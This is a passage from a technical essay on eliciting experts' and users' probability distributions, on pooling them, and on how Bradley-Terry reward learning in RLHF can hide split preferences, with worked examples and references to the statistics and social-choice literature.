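| 0 to 1 | 16.5% | 19.1% | 15% |
| 1 to 2 | 15.7% | 14.0% | 15% |
| 2 to 3 | 9.7% | 7.9% | 10% |

The normal curve makes −1 to 0 the most likely interval, but the expert considers it less likely than either of its neighbours. This dip proves that the expert's belief has at least two peaks, whatever method the analyst uses, because a single-peaked density cannot give probabilities that fall and then rise across intervals of equal width.

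If the expert rounds each cumulative answer to the nearest 5%, the dip disappears and some single-peaked curve fits the answers perfectly. Rounding to the nearest 1% preserves the dip. This density is a hard case because its two groups overlap heavily. If the belief were split between about 60 words and about 300, the dip would still appear with much coarser rounding.

Even with exact answers, the number of peaks depends partly on the analyst's judgement. A small extra peak could lie between two thresholds without changing any of the seven areas, so its plausibility depends on how smooth the analyst believes the density is. To see how much that belief matters, the analyst can count the drawn densities with three or more peaks, then repeat the count using a prior that allows less smooth densities.

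### Why two thresholds are too few

A normal distribution can match any two of an expert's answers exactly, whatever the shape of the expert's real belief, just as a Gaussian reward model can match the two threshold labels. A perfect fit to two answers is therefore no evidence that the belief is normally distributed.

A third answer can show that a normal distribution fitted to the first two does not match the expert's belief. In an example from *bayprior*, an expert gives a 25% probability that a drug's response rate is below 0.20, 60% that it is below 0.35 and 80% that it is below 0.50. The normal distribution fitted to the first two answers has mean 0.31 and standard deviation 0.16, and it puts 88% of the probability below 0.50 instead of 80%.

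The third threshold has to be where the fitted curve differs noticeably from the true distribution. In the 40/60 density, fitting a normal distribution to the answers at −1 and 1 gives a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 2.44. At 0, this curve predicts 54.5% and the true answer is 53.5%, a difference too small to notice. At −3, it predicts 13.3%, about twice the true 6.5%.

Three answers also can't show that a belief has two peaks. A single-peaked curve can always fit them if some probability lies between each pair of neighbouring thresholds and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The drug expert's answers, for example, are consistent with one lopsided peak. Four evenly spaced thresholds are the fewest that can reveal a dip, because they mark off three intervals of equal width. For the 40/60 density, thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1 would be enough.

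More answers do not help reveal a split if they are in the wrong places. Analysts often ask for the values that the quantity has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. For the 40/60 density, these are about −3.16, −1.78, −0.23, 1.30 and 2.96. Dividing the probability between neighbouring values by the distance between them gives average heights of 0.145, 0.161, 0.164 and 0.121. These rise and then fall, so a curve with a single peak can fit all five answers exactly. The trough is hidden because the median lies in it, so each middle interval averages part of the trough with a peak. An analyst who suspects a split should add evenly spaced thresholds across the middle of the range.

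### Asking about the peaks themselves

The analyst can also ask the expert where the peaks are. *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions* (Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, 2007) extends the Gaussian process method to use such answers. At a smooth peak the slope of the density is zero, and the slope of a Gaussian process is normally distributed, so the analyst can update on a stated peak in much the same way as on a stated probability. The extension also replaces the normal density at the centre of the prior with a t density, which has heavier tails. Moala and O'Hagan (2010) apply the Gaussian process approach to several unknowns at once, adding a few questions about joint probabilities. Joint beliefs matter if, for example, a person wants either short, informal summaries or long, formal ones.

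Another option is to ask for example values and how plausible each one is. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) fits the density directly to these judgements, contrary to the usual advice that people find densities too hard to judge. Plausibility judgements make a trough much more visible. In the 40/60 density, −0.4 is about 18% less plausible than −1.8, whereas under the matching normal curve it is 40% more plausible. The paper suggests prompting for both likely and unlikely examples. The unlikely ones are essential here because an expert who lists only likely values will never mention the trough.

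Comparisons ask less of the expert, who only has to say which of two values is more plausible. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that the expert answers by a random utility model such as Bradley-Terry, with the logarithm of the density p in place of the reward. With the standard amount of noise, the probability of choosing x over x′ is then

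$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+p(x')}$$

Under the 40/60 density, an expert would choose −1.8 over −0.4 in 55% of comparisons. Under the normal curve the figure would be 42%.

The method starts from the distribution of winning values. If the analyst draws both values in each comparison uniformly from a range, the density of winners at x is proportional to the probability that x beats a random alternative, which is the Borda count. For one person, this probability increases with p(x), so the winners' density has its peaks in the same places as p, but they are less pronounced. Mikkola and colleagues prove that, at every point, the slopes of log p and of the logarithm of the winners' density, p_w, have the same direction:

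$$\nabla\log p(x)=\tau(x)\,\nabla\log p_w(x)$$

They derive a formula for the factor τ(x), estimate it from the comparisons, and use a diffusion model to draw samples from p.

The exact density is identifiable only if the analyst knows the type and amount of noise in the answers. Its peaks are less sensitive to mistakes about the noise. If the noise follows Bradley-Terry and the analyst gets only its amount wrong, then with unlimited data they will recover a power of p instead of p. Raising a density to a positive power makes its peaks sharper or flatter but does not move, add or remove any.

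In tests with simulated experts, the method recovered distributions with several peaks much better than *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (2024), an earlier method from the same team. On a target shaped like two crescents, 2,000 comparisons gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.44, compared with 1.29 for the earlier method. Few people would answer 2,000 questions, but Mikkola and colleagues also show a good fit from 200 comparisons in two dimensions. They warn that the method may need careful tuning with fewer than about 100 comparisons per dimension. When they asked a language model 220 questions about Californian houses described by eight features, the estimated distributions of single features tended to look like bell curves. Even a flexible method can return a bell curve when it has so little data.

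### Working backwards from predictions

Experts often can't interpret the parameters of a statistical model, but they may still have a good idea of what the data will look like. In *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020) therefore ask experts for the probability that a future observation falls into each of several categories. An algorithm then searches for the prior whose predictions best match the answers. The analyst still chooses the prior's family, but it can be a mixture. In a simulation, about ten categories were enough to recover a two-group prior.

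However, predictions blur the prior because each observation includes noise, which can merge two peaks into one, just as response noise does. Recovering the prior's peaks requires knowing how much of the spread is noise, and predictions alone give only the total spread.

Hartmann and colleagues also estimate a number α that measures how well the fitted model reproduces the expert's answers. For n categories it is approximately

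$$\alpha\approx\frac{n-1}{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the predicted and stated probabilities, so a higher α means a better fit. Dividing the 40/60 density at the seven thresholds gives eight categories. The normal curve with the same mean and variance has a divergence of about 0.02 from them, and therefore an α of about 170. In the paper's user study, five doctoral students in computer science judged how tall males are at four ages. For the student whose results the paper tabulates, α was 6.9 when the questions concerned heights and 1.2 when they concerned the parameters of a growth model. By this standard, a bell curve that misses both peaks would look like an exceptionally good fit.

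### Flexible curves from neural networks

*Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2024) uses neural networks to represent the prior without assuming a parametric family. A normalizing flow takes draws from a simple distribution, here a normal one, and passes them through a series of reversible transformations. Each training iteration draws parameters from the current prior, simulates data, calculates the quantities the expert was asked about, and adjusts the network to bring those results closer to the expert's answers.

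The expert's answers are too few to constrain the flow fully. In the first test, the flow had 202,776 adjustable parameters, and the simulated expert supplied 11 numbers: five quantiles for each of two predictions and one correlation. Bockting and colleagues therefore trained the flow 30 times from different random starting points. The 30 priors were nearly the same in that test, but in a model comparing three groups, the priors for the differences between groups varied noticeably from run to run, even though the runs reproduced the expert's answers well.

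The flows recovered the skewness of lopsided priors. None of the four tests had a true prior with two peaks, so they do not show how well the method would find a split. Flows also have difficulty with well-separated peaks because they stretch and bend a single cloud of probability without tearing it, which leaves a thin bridge between the peaks. Mikkola and colleagues saw a related error in their earlier flow-based method, which put too much probability in regions that should have little.

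Flexible elicitation also requires more information from the expert. Bockting and colleagues had to supply the correlations between model parameters, which they acknowledge most experts can't reasonably be expected to know. A parametric family requires fewer answers because its assumptions determine the rest.

Bockting and Bürkner (2025) provide software, *elicito*, that can fit either a parametric family or a flow. They advise analysts to fit the prior several times, show the expert the range of results, and ask further questions if some look implausible. If several plausible priors remain, the analyst can choose one or average them. Averaging can change the number of peaks. Two single-peaked curves with distant centres average to a curve with two peaks, and several two-peaked curves with troughs in different places can average to one broad peak. An analyst who wants to know whether a belief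 is split should look at the individual curves before averaging.

### Which questions people answer well

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled the numbers that each participant saw, so they knew the correct answers. Some participants entered a whole distribution in a graphical interface, from which the researchers calculated averages, percentiles and intervals. Others stated those quantities directly. The graphical method was more accurate, both for individuals and for the group. This supports asking for a full histogram, although the study tested summary statistics of numbers people had just seen, not the number of peaks in their own beliefs or wishes.

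In one common format, the expert distributes chips over a row of intervals and so must round each probability to a whole number of chips. With 20 chips, each worth 5%, the closest match to the 40/60 density over its eight intervals is 1, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which has one peak. Showing a shallow trough would require more chips, each worth a smaller percentage.

An interface can also impose a distribution family. In *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, respondents in a US survey gave the lowest and highest inflation they expected, then used two sliders to adjust the mean and variance of a beta distribution. If this format were used for the length of news summaries, the shape would depend heavily on the range. Consider a belief split evenly between 60 and 300 words, with mean 180 and standard deviation 120. If the range is 0 to 360 words, the beta distribution with that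 mean and standard deviation shows a split, but its peaks are at 0 and 360 instead of 60 and 300. If the range is 0 to 1,000 words, the beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a single peak at about 92.

### From one person's beliefs to people's values

Much of this applies to learning what one person wants. Suppose a user of the news assistant likes 60-word summaries on weekdays and 300-word ones at weekends. The assistant could ask on how many days a week the user wants fewer than 90, 150, 210 and 270 words. The answer is five every time, which shows that the user never wants a summary between 90 and 270 words long. If the assistant asked only for an average and a spread, it would get a mean of about 129 words and a standard deviation of 108.

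Showing the respondent the fitted curve gives a second chance to catch the mistake. The University of Nottingham hosts an online elicitation tool with a "Fitting & Feedback" step for this purpose. Feedback is most useful when it includes something the person was not asked about. The user above may have no opinion about a standard deviation of 108, but can easily reject the statement "You most often want about 130 words." For the 40/60 density, the analyst could ask whether −1 to 0 is the most likely interval, as the normal curve implies.

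If several shapes still fit the answers, the assistant should keep them all and record how common each is among the plausible curves, for example that 80% have two peaks. A single best curve would hide that uncertainty from the next system that uses it.

Moving from one person to a population is harder because the elicited curve describes one person's beliefs. Suppose one developer of the assistant is sure that half of all users want short summaries and half want long ones, while another is sure that all users want the same length but has no idea which. If we ask what the next user will want, both developers will give the same two-peaked answer. To tell their beliefs apart, we would have to ask how likely a second user is to want a long summary if the first user does. The first developer would say 50%, and the second developer would say 100%.

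Comparisons pooled from many people are similarly ambiguous. A curve with peaks at 60 and 300 words might come from two groups that prefer different lengths, or from people who each like both. When Mikkola and colleagues discuss using their density as a reward model, they specify training it on one individual's comparisons rather than pooled data.

A developer could survey users instead of relying on anyone's beliefs about the population, but a survey has sampling error, whereas the imaginary expert's seven answers were exact. Suppose each user could report x, the reward for long summaries minus the reward for short ones, and the true distribution were the 40/60 density. The share of users with x between −1 and 0 would be only 1.4 percentage points lower than the share with x between 0 and 1. The survey would need about 6,700 users for that difference to be twice its standard error.

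## Combining the distributions of several people

A developer could elicit every user's distribution accurately and still lose the disagreement when combining those distributions into one. Statisticians call this step pooling or aggregation, and they developed it mainly for panels of experts, where it is nearly universal. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials and found only one that consulted several experts without combining their judgments.

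### Three ways to average two people

Suppose two users of the news assistant are each not quite sure of x, the reward of a long summary minus that of a short one, so each describes it as a distribution. One user gives N(−2, 1) and the other gives N(2, 1), and we weight the two equally.

Linear pooling averages the densities, with weights w that add up to 1:

$$p(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)$$

The mixture has mean 0, variance 5, and peaks near −2 and 2. Of the variance, 1 comes from the spread within the two distributions and 4 from the distance between their means.

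Logarithmic pooling multiplies the densities, using the weights as powers, and rescales the product by a constant k so that its area is 1:

$$p(x)=k\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

With both weights equal to ½, the exponent is −[(x + 2)² + (x − 2)²]/4, which simplifies to −x²/2 − 2. Apart from the constant −2, this is the exponent of a standard normal density, so the pool is N(0, 1).

Quantile averaging takes the mean of the users' quantiles at each probability level. The two users' 10% quantiles are −3.28 and 0.72, which average to −1.28, the 10% quantile of N(0, 1). The other quantiles also match, so this method also gives N(0, 1). *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out that quantile averaging of normal distributions always produces another normal distribution.

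Each user gives x only a 16% chance of lying between −1 and 1, and so does the linear pool. The other two methods give it 68%. They put the most probability near indifference, which both users consider unlikely. For the camps in the opening example, centred on 60 and 300 words with standard deviations of 20, both methods would give a bell curve centred on 180 words with a standard deviation of 20. This is worse than the single bell curve fitted earlier, which was at least wide.

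The logarithmic pool and the quantile average differ when one person is more certain than the other. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares linear and quantile averages of the pair in the right-hand column below:

| Method | Means −2 and 2, standard deviations 1 and 1 | Means 1 and 3, standard deviations 0.25 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Two peaks, mean 0, standard deviation 2.24 | Two peaks, mean 2, standard deviation 1.08 |
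| Logarithmic pool | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Normal, mean 1.4, standard deviation 0.32 |
| Quantile average | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Normal, mean 2, standard deviation 0.38 |

The logarithmic pool leans towards the more certain person. Among users, this would give more influence to whoever is surest of their own taste.

According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the logarithmic pool minimises the average KL divergence to the individual distributions, which is why it lies in the middle. The divergence from the pool, N(0, 1), to each user's distribution is 2. Adopting one user's distribution instead would give divergences of 0 and 8, an average of 4.

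The software package *bayprior* can compute the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap, as a check before pooling. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. According to the package's documentation, pooling may obscure a genuine disagreement when the coefficient is low. It is about 0.14 for the two users, and about 0.79 in the package's own example, where two clinical experts expect response rates of 30% and 42%, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 percentage points.

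Those two experts' means are too close together for their linear pool to have two peaks. Even when a linear pool has two peaks, they are lost if the developer passes on only its mean and variance.

### One person's veto

If one person gives a value zero density, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever everyone else thinks. *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, notes that a single expert can eliminate information from the others this way. If one user rules out summaries over 100 words and another rules out those under 200, the product of their densities is zero everywhere and no logarithmic pool exists. Quantile averaging gives no one a veto, but it can put most of its probability on values that everyone rules out. If one user's wishes are spread evenly over 20 to 100 words and another's over 200 to 400, the quantile average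 runs from 110 to 250 words, and 64% of it lies between 100 and 200 words, the range that both users rule out.

Taking low probabilities seriously makes sense when they reflect evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with experts looking for a monster under a bed. Suppose the monster is under one of three beds, and two experts each check a different bed, see nothing, and give it a 0.1% chance. Each splits the remaining probability equally between the other two beds. The linear pool gives the unchecked bed about 50%, and the logarithmic pool gives it 92%. Someone who had checked both beds would give it 99.6%, which is much closer to the logarithmic pool's result.

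A user who rejects long summaries has made no such search. The low density they assign to long summaries gives no information about what anyone else wants, and treating it as a veto removes an option that other people value.

### Asking what an impartial observer would believe

Experts can also combine their judgments by discussion. A widely used procedure for this is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), Anthony O'Hagan, one of SHELF's developers, describes a workshop where five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035.

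Each expert first wrote down a plausible range, median and quartiles in private. The facilitator then revealed all the answers and asked the experts to explain their differences, referring where possible to a shared dossier of evidence. Finally, the experts agreed on the probabilities that a rational impartial observer might hold after seeing their judgments and hearing the discussion. They did not have to adopt this view, and O'Hagan expects experts to leave with different beliefs. The answer to "Whose probability distribution is this?" is then the imagined observer's, and O'Hagan thinks there is no such answer for pooling formulas.

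In O'Hagan's experience, experts have always managed to agree on the observer's view. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* is less optimistic about discussion in general, and notes that experts sometimes split into groups, each with its own distribution. Experts can also agree because they defer to a senior colleague or want to reach agreement. The facilitator therefore checks whether the group is more certain than the spread of private answers would justify. In the workshop, the group gave a 20% chance to an increase of more than 4%, although only one expert had privately given it less than a 25% chance. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons for this, but admits that the written record omits them.

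The last step can also hide a split. In this workshop, the group gave only three probabilities and the facilitator fitted a standard distribution to them, so the procedure could not record that an impartial observer was torn between two views.

### Experts as noisy readings of one truth

A more formal approach treats each expert's distribution as data, with which the analyst updates a prior of their own. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) calls this the Bayesian method. In a simple hierarchical version, expert i's estimate is

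$$y_i=\theta+b_i+e_i$$

where θ is the truth, b_i is that expert's personal bias, with variance τ², and e_i is a further error, here with variance 1. If the estimates are −2 and 2, the biases are zero and the analyst starts with a flat prior, the posterior for θ is N(0, ½). It is narrower than the logarithmic pool because the model counts the estimates as two independent pieces of evidence.

Allowing for bias by setting τ² to 7, which matches the observed spread, widens the posterior to N(0, 4), but the peak stays at 0. With 100 experts, half at −2 and half at 2, the same method gives a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the analyst becomes nearly certain of 0 even though no expert proposed it.

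The two-stage population model used for shrinkage has almost the same equations as this one, but it was meant to estimate each person's own reward. This model treats the centre as the truth and each person's distance from it as an error.

### How much experts differ, and whether the pool matters

In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) measured how much experts' priors differ. Six psychologists described the small-to-medium effects they would expect in their own fields. For the standardised difference between two groups, the peaks of their priors ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. The researchers then used each prior to reanalyse 1,710 published tests.

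Most pairs of priors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90% of tests. The exceptions were pairs that included the expert who expected the smallest effects, where agreement fell as low as 77.5%. Agreement on whether the evidence was strong fell as low as 47%, but no two priors led to strong evidence for opposite conclusions. The study compared individual priors without pooling them, so it shows how much one expert's view can matter but not which way of pooling them is best.

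*Assessing uncertainty in sighting records* (Lee, Black and colleagues, 2015) compared linear and logarithmic pooling. Five experts judged 32 reported sightings of the Barbary lion, a North African lion that is now extinct. They scored how distinguishable the animal was, how competent the observer was and whether anyone could verify the report. Both pooling methods gave a median probability of about 0.65 that a sighting was valid. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of method. When the experts were asked directly how likely each sighting was to be genuine, the median was above 0.75, and the sighting ranked most reliable changed in both Algeria and Morocco.

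That similarity is reassuring only for judgments that overlap, since neither study involved two groups with widely separated judgments. Lee and colleagues found larger differences between the pools when the individual scores varied more, and their experts had discussed the sightings before giving final scores.

Quantile averaging has a mixed record even on factual questions. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that it always gives a lower variance than linear pooling, which can help when the linear pool is too wide. But *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* tested it on 49 expert studies and rejected its accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of them. The same test rejected only 3 of the pools that weighted experts by past performance.

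Some analysts use several pools instead of one. *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* describes a trial analysis with one pooled prior for all experts, one for doctors and one for nurses. This shows whether the conclusion depends on whose opinions the prior includes.

### One right answer or several

Averaging works well for facts because experts' errors can cancel. If experts give estimates x_i with average x̄, and the truth is t, then

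$$(\bar x-t)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-t)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The left-hand side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the expected squared error of an expert picked at random, and the second is the variance of the experts' estimates. For estimates of −2 and 2, that variance is 4, so the squared error of the average is 4 lower than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen expert, whatever the true value is.

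Now let −2 and 2 be the rewards of two users. There is no shared t, because each user's own reward is the right answer for that user. A system that acts on the average has a squared error of (x̄ − x_i)² for user i, and the mean of these errors is again 4. When people want different things, averaging adds a mean error equal to the variance between them, which is the same amount it removes when they estimate one fact.

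The same contrast appears when the distributions are updated on new evidence. Suppose the two distributions are experts' beliefs about one physical quantity, and a measurement with noise variance 1 gives a value of 1. Updating the linear pool gives 88% of the weight to the expert whose distribution is centered at 2. This is appropriate because the experts had competing beliefs about the same quantity, and that expert predicted the measurement better. If the distributions instead describe two users' rewards, measuring one user's reward is no reason to give the other user less weight.

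The weights also mean something different when the distributions describe users' values. In *Combining probability distributions* (2015), they represent the reliability of each opinion. Analysts can estimate reliability by asking experts "seed" questions with known answers, but no such answers exist for how much someone should like long summaries. In their review of prior elicitation, Mikkola and colleagues draw a related distinction between parameters that have a meaning outside the model, such as the weight of a star, and those that have meaning only within it. Learned rewards are closer to the second kind. In a linear pool of users' distributions, the natural weights are the users' shares of the population, and choosing others means deciding whose wishes count more.

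Pooling is still appropriate for factual questions about values. The question "What share of users prefer long summaries?" has one right answer, so combining several developers' estimates can reduce error. An impartial observer could also answer it, and might conclude that the share is close to half. But the observer would have to take a side or invent a compromise to say how good long summaries are.

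Summer-school slides from the University of Bristol (2013) distinguish three aims of structured expert judgment: a political compromise, a census of views and a rational consensus based on evidence. A linear pool weighted by population serves as a census of views. The formulas that produce N(0, 1) suit reaching a consensus on a fact, but applying them to users' rewards imposes a compromise that nobody has negotiated.

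### Disagreements that discussion can narrow

People can disagree about what is good even when they share the same values. One user may prefer short summaries only because they believe that long ones contain more errors. Another may have clicked without reading to the end. If they learn the error rates or take more time, their preferences may converge, and a system that preserved the original split would preserve a mistake. Stefan and colleagues list similar explanations for an expert whose judgment differs from the others': a minority belief, different information, a misunderstanding of the task or a lack of effort. They suggest going back to the expert to find out which applies.

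Developers could separate these explanations with an experiment. They would record users' preferences and beliefs about the summaries' accuracy, then randomly assign users to two groups. After a week, one group would answer again, and the other would read an independent check of the summaries' accuracy before answering again. Suppose the variance between users, after removing response noise, starts at 4 and falls to 3.6 in the group that only answers again and to 1 in the group that reads the check. Then about 10% of the original disagreement came from hasty answers or passing moods, 65% depended on information about accuracy, and 25% remained.

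Discussion needs a stricter test, because people may give in to social pressure. Developers could vary which view has the majority in each discussion group, then ask everyone again in private some weeks later. If people had corrected a factual error, groups with opposite majorities should move towards the same answer. If each group moved towards its own majority, conformity would be the more likely explanation, and the narrower distribution would reflect what the group's members want no better than the one before discussion.

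People can hold false beliefs for years, so disagreement that remains after all this may still rest on an error nobody has checked. It helps to ask users a conditional question, such as "If both summaries were equally accurate, which would you prefer?" If they still give opposite answers, their disagreement does not come from beliefs about accuracy, and a developer would need another reason to average it out.

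## How hidden disagreement changes what a system chooses

Some decisions depend only on averages. If a developer has to give every user the same response and wants the highest average reward, a bell curve with the right mean leads to the same choice as a two-peaked mixture.

Aouad and colleagues justify this aim with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that individual and social preferences between lotteries both follow the standard axioms of expected utility, that social preferences treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank lotteries by the sum of people's utilities. Aouad and colleagues note that the theorem does not quite apply to their rewards, which are for definite outcomes rather than lotteries. Adding utilities also requires a common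 unit. Bradley-Terry rewards are scaled by response noise, so someone who answers consistently counts for more than someone who cares just as much but answers less consistently.

### A compromise that satisfies almost nobody

Suppose each user has an ideal level of formality for summaries. In half the population, the ideals are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5. In the other half, they are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A single normal distribution fitted to the whole population has mean 0 and variance 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, so its standard deviation is about 2.06.

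If a user's loss is the squared distance between their ideal and the chosen level a, the average loss is 4.25 + a². Only the mean and variance enter this formula, so 0 is the best choice whether the developer uses the bell curve or the true distribution. But suppose users are satisfied only if the level is within 1 of their ideal:

| Chosen level | Satisfied, according to the fitted normal | Actually satisfied |
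|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2% |
| 2 | 24% | 48% |

A developer who relies on the fitted curve chooses 0 and satisfies almost nobody. Choosing 2, or −2, would satisfy nearly half the users.

The compromise becomes a good choice again if people are more tolerant. If they accept anything within 3 of their ideal, a level of 0 satisfies 98% of them and a level of 2 satisfies only 51%. The compromise becomes the better choice at a tolerance of about 2, which is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of each group. To judge whether the hidden shape matters, a developer therefore needs to know how quickly people's satisfaction falls as a response moves away from their ideal.

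### Why Bradley-Terry learning counts votes

Shape can also matter when the aim is the highest average reward, because a Bradley-Terry learner with unlimited votes ranks responses by Borda count instead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let D be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison, and let p(y, z) be the share of people who choose y over z. The Borda count of y is the average of p(y, z) over responses z drawn from D. Training maximises the likelihood of the votes, and setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

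$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher learned reward. The proof doesn't require people to agree or to choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

The proof assumes that each response can have any reward, independently of the others. Real reward models share parameters across responses, so their ranking can differ from the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that when rewards are linear in fixed features, the learned rewards can rank one response above another even if everyone in the population prefers the other. If developers replace the vote shares with majority labels before training, the learner instead ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

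Borda count still ranks responses in the same order as average reward when people's deviations from the averages are independent and identically distributed across responses. The difference between any two deviations is then symmetric around zero and has the same distribution for every pair, so the share of votes for y over z depends only on the difference between their average rewards. Under a technical condition that rules out flat stretches, the share always rises with that difference. Opposed camps violate the independence assumption because someone who likes long summaries more than average tends to like short ones less than average.

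Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that if people always choose what they prefer and the developer samples options evenly, an option's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking. Borda count therefore depends only on how many other options people like less, whereas average reward depends on how much they like the option. Strong feelings carry less weight under Borda count, which also has advantages, since a system that caters to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

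The learner's ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward even when a majority prefers the better option in every pair. Suppose 60% of users have rewards of 10, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C, and the other 40% have rewards of 0, 2 and 1. A has by far the highest average reward, 6, and wins 60% of the votes against each of the others. But B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the learner ranks B first. The majority could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to reward such misreporting.

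### Students who need a grant, readers who want a summary

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm of discounting strong preferences with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For low-income students, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Suppose that including it raises the reward by 10 for the 20% of students with low incomes and lowers it by 1 for the other 80%. The average reward then rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if students choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, only about 42% of their choices favour including the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

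*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a way to identify who bears such a loss, by comparing each person's reward under the learned system with their reward under the system that maximises average reward. Here, every low-income student loses 10 and everyone else gains 1, for an average loss of 1.2. A developer who surveyed satisfaction would find four in five users better off.

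In the grant example a majority outvotes a minority. Shirali and colleagues describe a case in which the option that wins is one that hardly anyone feels strongly about. Three equally large groups of readers have these rewards for summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
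| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average share of votes against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. A single Bradley-Terry model fits these votes perfectly and assigns medium a reward only 0.013 above the others.

The harm from such a small error depends on how hard the developer optimises. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses with high learned rewards while staying close to a reference policy, usually the model before this training. In the ideal case, it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^{br}, where r is the learned reward and b is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference policy produces each length equally often, b = 10 raises the share of medium summaries from 33% to 36%, and b = 100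 raises it to 64%. With the true average rewards, b = 10 would have reduced the share to under 2%.

Knowing which group each vote comes from makes it possible to correct the ranking. If one reader from each group chooses between short and medium, then under Bradley-Terry the odds of all three choosing short rather than all three choosing medium are e raised to the sum of their reward differences. The sum is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so unanimous votes favour short by 2.7 to 1. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a training method that recovers the ranking by average reward but discards every comparison on which the groups disagree. They prove that, with more than three groups, any consistent method that, like theirs, trains the language model without a separate reward model must also discard those comparisons.

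A test of the method used pairs of chatbot responses and three groups of simulated users, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9%. Ignoring the groups therefore caused a modest error, at least for these three.

### A survey question about electric cars

Shirali and colleagues also looked for the problem in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party or declined to say (7%). They then used a choice model to infer each group's rewards for the four answers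 from its members' responses.

With evenly sampled comparisons, Borda count ranked C first, although C was only the second or third choice of each group. Average reward favoured D, the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of the small unaligned group. So the two rules can choose different answers when applied to rewards inferred from real responses. But the respondents described their own plans and did not vote on a collective answer. The inferred rewards are also the same for everyone within a group.

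In the electric-car question, moving only 20% of the sampling probability between answers changed the Borda winner. Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases, about a fifth of the total, and the top answer in 136. Half of the 306 altered rankings required moving less than 23% of the probability.

Language models make uneven sampling likely because they often generate many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as a separate opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, although someone still has to define when two responses are close.

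### How much average reward can be lost

Individual examples do not show how bad the loss can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by distortion, a worst-case ratio:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\frac{\text{highest achievable average reward}}{\text{average reward of the learned policy}}$$

The analysis scales each person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1, assumes Bradley-Terry choices, where a person chooses A over B with probability σ(β(r_A − r_B)), and lets the number of votes go to infinity. The sensitivity β measures how reliably people choose the better option. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

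Some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose that about 20% of users give one special response a reward of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 80% give the special response 0 and everything else 0.1. With the right group sizes, every vote splits evenly. The special response has an average reward of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but no method can find it from anonymous votes. With many responses to choose from, even a lucky guess is unlikely. In the worst version of this construction, every method that gets one vote per person has a distortion of at least

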